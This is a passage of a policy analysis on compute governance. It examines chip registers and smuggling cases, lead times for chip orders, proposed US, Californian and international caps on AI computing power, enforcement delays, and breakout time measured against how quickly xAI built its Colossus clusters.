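If the 50,000 uncounted chips were as fast as H100s, they equaled half of the original Colossus. At 40% of peak speed, they could pass 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months, so a national register with an error of that size could miss a frontier training run. At least four months also passed between the start of the inquiry and the request for Nvidia's records, about as long as xAI took to build Colossus. A standing register would have removed that wait, but not the counting error. Bloomberg could spot the later imports because Malaysia's trade records don't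 come from Nvidia, which is a good argument for giving any register a second, independent source.

Governments in the region have begun their own checks. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Malaysia is investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary re-exported AI hardware, and that Megaspeed has announced an audit of its inventory. Singapore has charged an executive over purchases of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips. At eight chips per server, they would hold more than 7,000 chips.

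Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight international proposals. Seven include a register of chip locations, but only two include measures to detect illegal trade in chips. Given the Megaspeed case, more of them should probably include such measures.

### Objections to tracking

Companies are most likely to object on grounds of commercial secrecy, which is a reasonable concern. An authority can address it by keeping chip orders confidential, as Commerce would have done with the cluster reports under the 2023 executive order. The public would then be unable to check the data, so inspections would matter more.

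Personal privacy is less of a problem while the rules cover only data center chips. Scher and Thiergart fear that developers might learn to pool gaming cards for training, which could extend tracking into people's homes. Baker and colleagues worry more that verification could give a few actors too much power, because it could concentrate sensitive information with them and because some tools that check a chip could also shut it down. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

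Cost is a weaker objection. The GB300 chips that Megaspeed imported were worth about $45,000 each, so spending $100 to track one would add 0.2% to its price. Inspections would cost more, especially if authorities wanted them often and without notice.

Chips already sold are harder to track. Epoch AI has not traced about 4.5 million frontier AI chips to a particular company. It attributes 1.1 million of these to China, and the other 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller and unknown owners. A new register would have to rely on owners to declare their chips. Many older chips also lack the security features needed for reliable location checks, though Baker and colleagues think engineers could attach monitoring devices to some of them.

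Production outside the tracked supply chain is the most serious gap for an international agreement. No American sales record would include the roughly 113,000 Huawei chips that analysts think are in Horinger. Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any factory that inspectors can't monitor, and they think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today. But Huawei's suppliers are already known, and monitoring them would require China's consent. China seems unlikely to consent soon, since Beijing has denounced even the current American bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

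### When the order comes first

Fast construction strengthens the case for recording chip orders, because it shortens the warning from watching a building site but doesn't change how long chips take to arrive. If xAI waited 20 weeks for its first rack, it ordered the rack 159 days before training began. That lead time would have been the same even if the building had taken two years.

The table compares the date of the order with the start of site work at three sites. For Colossus 2, it assumes the racks arrived 91 days before the first cluster came online, which is the period SpaceX gave its investors. It assumes the same gap for Abilene.

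| Site | Site work to first racks | Chip order, if delivery took 20 weeks | Chip order, if delivery took 30 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | 40–70 days | 70–100 days before site work | 140–170 days before |
| Colossus 2 | About 140 days | At about the same time | About 70 days before |
| Abilene | About 390 days | About 250 days after | About 180 days after |

At Abilene, an authority watching the land would have had earlier warning than one tracking chip orders. Even if the chips had taken a year to arrive, the order would have come almost a month after land clearing began. Companies that buy chips for many sites at once may order earlier, but an authority could then learn little about any one site from the order.

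An authority that wants early notice of both kinds of project needs sellers to report large orders and builders to report site work. For projects in the United States, order reports would be a fairly small addition to the records Nvidia and its partners already keep for their own purposes, and they would be worth having even if location checks turn out to be easy to fool. They would not reveal a company filling a new building with chips it already owns, so somebody would still have to watch the buildings.

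## Could a country cap computing power before builders outran it?

Early notice of a cluster is most useful if an authority can act on it, and the strongest action a government could take is to cap computing power. A national cap could come in time if it took effect on the day it became law and covered the conversion of old buildings. Most current proposals would take effect far more slowly than xAI builds clusters. If a cap applies only to training, a developer that already has the chips can also break it within hours or weeks without building anything.

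### Four things a government could cap

A government could cap data center construction, the total stock of AI chips, the size of a training run, or the growth of each developer. The table shows how each cap would have affected Colossus if it had been in force before work began in May 2024.

| What the cap limits | Effect on Colossus | Easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | Stops the project, if converting a factory counts as construction | Rent or buy a data center that already exists |
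| Total stock of chips | Leaves xAI to compete for chips within the national total | Take over chips from another owner |
| Size of a training run | Lets xAI build the cluster and serve users, but not train Grok 3 | Train in secret, since no building work gives it away |
| A developer's growth | Delays the cluster | Start a new company |

A cap on the national stock of chips would have affected xAI less than it seems, because some of xAI's chips came from Tesla's order, and moving them to another American company would not have changed the total. To limit xAI itself, the government would have needed to cap each owner's chips. Either cap would depend on a reliable chip register.

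A growth cap is hardest to design for newcomers. If a rule let each developer double its chips every year, a company with 20,000 chips would need about 2.3 years to reach 100,000. A company with no chips could not acquire any, so the rule would need to give it a starting allowance. A large allowance would let a newcomer build a cluster the size of Colossus immediately, while a small one would protect established companies from competition.

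### The Sanders moratorium

The clearest proposal for a construction cap is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), or S. 4214, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 25 March 2026. It would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers from the day of enactment, including at sites already under construction.

The bill covers a site in either of two cases:

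- Its owner or operator uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill doesn't define.
- It has more than 20 megawatts of power capacity, and it either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or has liquid cooling for its hardware.

Twenty megawatts is enough for about 13,000 H100s at the original Colossus's ratio of power to chips. Colossus was far above that, so the bill would cover it if fitting out an old factory counts as construction. It probably does, because the bill's definition of a data center includes equipment and server racks as well as buildings.

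The ban on upgrades matters almost as much. Without it, owners could keep adding computing power by replacing old chips with faster ones. The chips at Colossus 2 deliver about 60% more speed than H100s from the same amount of electric power. But the bill doesn't define "upgrade", so the government would have to decide whether an owner may replace a broken chip with a newer model.

The moratorium has no end date. It would last until Congress passed laws that require the federal government to review and approve AI products before release, prevent job losses from AI, and share the industry's wealth with the public. The laws would also have to ensure that new data centers create union jobs and do not raise consumers' electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. Affected communities would have to get the power to reject data centers, and one of the laws would have to end the moratorium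 explicitly. These conditions are in effect a list of demands, because a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of them.

Enforcement looks weak. The Energy Department could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but the bill sets no fines. xAI ran its turbines in Memphis for about a year before it had an air permit, so a threat to withhold permits might not have deterred it. A court could presumably still order a builder to stop.

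The moratorium also wouldn't restrict finished clusters, whatever their owners trained on them. The department's quarterly reports would cover things like energy, water, noise and wages, but wouldn't have to include the number of chips or the models in training.

A ban that takes effect on enactment avoids a gap between law and enforcement, but companies can still build while Congress debates the bill. A company that had started work when Sanders introduced his bill, and had built as fast as xAI, would have finished on 25 July 2026.

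### Limits on the developer

The SAFE AI Act would regulate the companies that develop AI. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the bill on 19 November 2026. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. A fuller draft followed in early December.

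*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) singles out a power that the draft would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI could make companies keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on "inputs to the development of frontier models", the most obvious of which is computing power. Under such a rule, xAI might have been free to build Colossus but not to use all of it on Grok 3.

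Two rival bills, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act as revised by Representative Lori Trahan, wouldn't grant this power. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before a company releases an advanced model. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues.

California may use that freedom. On 7 December 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, large developers would publish monthly reports, subject to independent verification, on how they divide their computing power among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. The bill would also cap the computing power used to build more capable systems. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving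 AI* (2026) describes this as a limit on the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving labs can devote to AI that improves itself. The state's emergency services office would adjust the cap every quarter.

A builder can easily outgrow a cap set as a share of its computing power. If xAI could have used only half its chips for development, it would have had 50,000 for that purpose in the first stage of Colossus. After the cluster doubled, it would have had 100,000, as many as the entire first stage contained. The doubling took 92 days by xAI's count, about one quarter, so a cap adjusted quarterly could be one doubling behind. Quarterly adjustments would still be much more frequent than the two-year reviews in the original FRONTIER Act. But the office would do better to set an absolute limit, or to require notice of planned expansions so that it could lower the share beforehand.

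The focus on five labs also leaves out newcomers. A startup like Reflection AI could rent the computing power for a frontier model before anyone adds it to the list.

### A ceiling agreed with China

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligent AI an extinction risk, have drafted the strictest cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The ceiling is a fifth of the computation OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b, a model it released openly in 2025, and one five-hundredth of the amount used for Grok 4.

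The idea of capping computing power by treaty is older. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* presents a draft treaty built around a similar ban. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that would set legally binding limits for member countries and could lower them as algorithms improved.

MIRI's proposal covers unusually small clusters. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together over any network. In April 2026 MIRI added a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The memory limit makes it more expensive to spread a secret run over many small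 sites.

Sixteen H100s working at 40% of their peak speed need about five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, so one unregistered cluster of this size poses little threat to the ceiling. But it could reach the lower threshold of 10²² in about 18 days, so the approval rule for mid-sized runs would rely partly on developers' honesty.

Colossus had more than 6,000 times the permitted number of chips and could have passed the ceiling in seven hours. The treaty would have let it run existing models, but only with monitors who could tell within a day whether it was serving models or training them. Scher and colleagues propose first giving inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips, then replacing some visits with tamper-resistant mechanisms built into the chips.

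They concede that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist. Governments could take the lighter step of preparing now and deciding about a halt later. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, mentions this option but recommends against it, on the grounds that the danger is already clear enough. For anyone less certain of that, preparation seems better, because counting chips and training inspectors take time and would be useful under almost any cap.

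### From the vote to enforcement

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after enactment, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the Act's biggest problem. The table compares this delay and the European Union's with the 122 days xAI took to build Colossus.

| Measure | Delay | Number of 122-day builds |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders moratorium | None after enactment | 0 |
| SAFE AI Act, emergency orders | Almost none | 0 |
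| SAFE AI Act, most other measures | 18 months, or about 548 days | 4.5 |
| EU AI Act, final approval to the first duties for general-purpose models | 438 days | 3.6 |
| EU AI Act, final approval to enforcement of those duties | 803 days | 6.6 |

EU governments gave the AI Act final approval on 21 May 2024, less than three weeks after xAI started work in Memphis. By 2 August 2026, when the European Commission could begin enforcing the Act's duties for general-purpose models, xAI had finished Colossus, doubled it and taken Colossus 2 past a gigawatt.

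Delay harms a construction cap more than a reporting rule, because a reporting rule can still cover old clusters, while a cap usually leaves existing sites in place. Delay also gives companies a reason to build as much as they can before the cap takes effect. Colossus 2 took 15.5 months to reach a gigawatt. If a cap took effect 18 months after enactment, a developer that started on the day of enactment and built at the same pace would finish two and a half months before the deadline.

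Such a rush would weaken the SAFE AI Act less than it would weaken a construction ban with the same delay. Once the Act's powers began, CAISI could limit how much of a cluster a developer used for new models, regardless of when the developer had built it. The emergency orders are less help during the wait, since they are for models that pose a serious and immediate danger and could not stop construction.

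Governments can move faster when they don't have to pass a law. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. But hiring an auditor is a much smaller demand than leaving $10 billion of hardware idle, and a cap without a statute behind it would probably face a lawsuit at once.

### Breakout time

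Breakout time is how long an actor that stops complying with a cap would need to build or train what the cap forbids. The term comes from nuclear policy. The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year from a bomb, so that others would have time to react to a violation.

*AI breakout time*, an essay from September 2026, applies the idea to a pause in AI development. It argues that the permitted level of AI should depend on how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from there to a dangerous level. A government could lengthen that time by permitting only weaker models, limiting chips more tightly, or both. The essay recommends a breakout time of two to three years, partly because forecasts of AI progress are so uncertain that an estimate of three years might turn out to be one.

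For a cap on computing power, the calculation is simpler:

time to respond = breakout time − time to detect the breakout − time to agree on a response

The breakout time depends mostly on what the actor already has. In the first case below, a company or government stops complying with a training cap when it already has 100,000 H100s running, for example to serve users. In the second, it has to order chips and power. It prepares a building and rents turbines during the 20 to 30 weeks before its first racks arrive, then needs 52 to 82 days to install the rest of the chips, as xAI did. In the third, it waits four years for a grid connection, the national average. All three cases assume that the chips run at 40% of peak speed.

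| Milestone | Chips and power in hand | Must order both, at xAI's pace | Must order both, and waits for the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips running | Day 0 | Day 192–292 | About day 1,460 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Day 29 | Day 221–321 | About day 1,490 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | Day 146 | Day 338–438 | About day 1,610 |

In the first case, if the authority needs 30 days to notice and 60 more to agree on a response, the actor will have passed 10²⁶ FLOP two months before anyone acts. In the second case, the same authority still has four to eight months left after agreeing on a response. So a training cap needs constant monitoring of existing clusters, whereas a cap on chips or construction can work with slower institutions.

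Even the second case falls well short of two to three years, at least when measured by the time to reach a given number of FLOP. The essay counts the time to dangerous capabilities, which is harder to estimate. Only a wait for grid power or a refusal to sell the chips would give that much time. An actor that had to build its own leading-edge chip factory would need four or five years for the factory alone.

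The estimates also change while a cap is in force. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause during which two rival countries stop improving their AI but keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months. At the start, the trailing country would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader. Two years later, it would need only 5.7 months. Each side then has less time to respond to cheating and has to spend more on monitoring to deter it. In Gan's example, that spending stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

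These dates are illustrative because they rest on assumed values for both countries, but the mechanism is hard to dispute. A training run the size of Grok 4's takes 146 days on 100,000 H100s, but after two years of such doublings the same owner could do it in nine days. A government that wants a training cap to last should therefore also stop the stock of chips from growing.

How fast others can build also affects how much notice a country should have to give before leaving a treaty. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines a country outside the treaty that has obtained enough chips to match the leaders and is starting to build. Members would need to be able to leave before it overtook them. Finke recommends a four-month notice period because that is the record build time for a frontier data center. In an earlier study of 86 international agreements, only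 about 28% had a shorter notice period.

MIRI's draft treaty would require 12 months' notice before a country withdraws. A long notice period protects the countries that stay in, since they learn early that another is leaving, but a country that fears being overtaken may refuse to sign or may cheat. Four months seems too short if the departing country already has large clusters, because it could pass 10²⁶ FLOP about a month after its notice ran out. A treaty could instead make the period depend on how many chips a country holds. Finke notes that build times may also fall, especially if the treaty restricts small data centers, and then even four months would be too long.

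### How far nuclear inspections are a guide

Writers on verification use the nuclear comparison fairly cautiously. *AI breakout time* finds the supply chain for AI chips easier to control than the one for uranium centrifuges, since only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. But a better AI model helps its owner develop the next one, whereas having half the uranium for a bomb doesn't help enrich the other half. Millions of AI chips are also already in use and poorly monitored, while Iran had no bomb when it signed its nuclear agreement.

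Baker and colleagues borrow a more practical idea from nuclear non-proliferation, where other states may take a refusal to cooperate with inspectors as a sign of a violation, and a treaty can make the refusal itself a violation. This would save time under a cap on computing power, because other countries could respond to a refusal without first proving what was happening at the site.

The technology for remote checks is not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around monitoring devices in or attached to chips until researchers make substantial progress, though interviews and whistleblower programs need little preparation. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic, concluding that verifying rules on AI in data centers appears possible within a few years, given serious effort. That is a reasonable time to prepare a treaty, but builders could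 finish several more sites the size of Colossus 2 in the same period, so countries would need human inspectors from the start.

### China, relocation and the push to build

Competition with China is the most serious objection to a cap in one country. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. In Gan's model, catching up takes 12 months, because a follower makes most of its early progress by copying the leader and has less to copy as the gap closes. Either way, the lead would be gone before most of the SAFE AI Act took effect. A cap on computing power alone would shrink the lead less than a full pause, since developers could keep improving their algorithms and data.

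Companies could also move their projects abroad. Sanders's bill tries to prevent this by banning exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. Hardly any country has laws on union jobs, consumer electricity bills and AI approval like those the bill demands, so the ban would be nearly complete. It wouldn't stop an American developer from renting chips already abroad, nor would it affect Huawei's production. An international coalition would have more control. MIRI argues that countries that control advanced chips, chip factories and cloud services could deter and detect projects in countries that refused to join.

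Federal policy has mostly favored construction over limits. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centers and the power plants that serve them (Executive Order 14318). IFP, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to ensure that companies can build data centers in America. It also wants the government to track chip sales and prepare verification measures with China. The combination makes sense because a country can build quickly and still keep the ability to stop, but the more it builds, the shorter everyone's breakout time becomes.

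Faster federal permits would have made little difference to the first stage of Colossus, because xAI didn't wait for the county's air permit or the TVA's approval before running its chips.

Local voters, by contrast, sided against data centers on 3 November 2026 in nearly all of the 41 ballot measures that CNBC counted in ten states, as Political Wire reported. These votes may block particular sites and could discourage investors elsewhere. They don't amount to a national cap, because a developer can look for another county. They would also rarely come in time to stop a builder as fast as xAI, whose Colossus cluster had been running for at least two months by the November 2024 election.

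### Do slow permits already act as a brake?

Some opponents of new rules might argue that slow permits and a crowded grid already limit computing power in America. They would be partly right, because companies would almost certainly have built more by now without the long waits for power.

But these delays have mainly slowed builders that wait for permits and grid power. xAI used turbines and reached a gigawatt about ten months faster than Amazon, which used grid power. If permits are the only limit, companies that find an exemption or start before the paperwork is complete have the advantage. Those companies also give utilities and permit offices the least notice.

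As the queue for turbines grows, getting on-site power could become almost as slow as connecting to the grid for anyone who hasn't already reserved the equipment. So far, though, any delays have not stopped the largest sites from growing very fast.

Slow permits are also a poor substitute for a cap because nobody can adjust them to the risk from AI. A county health department can refuse a turbine that pollutes too much, but it has no authority to refuse one because of the model the turbine will help train. It has to approve a turbine that is clean enough, even during an AI emergency.
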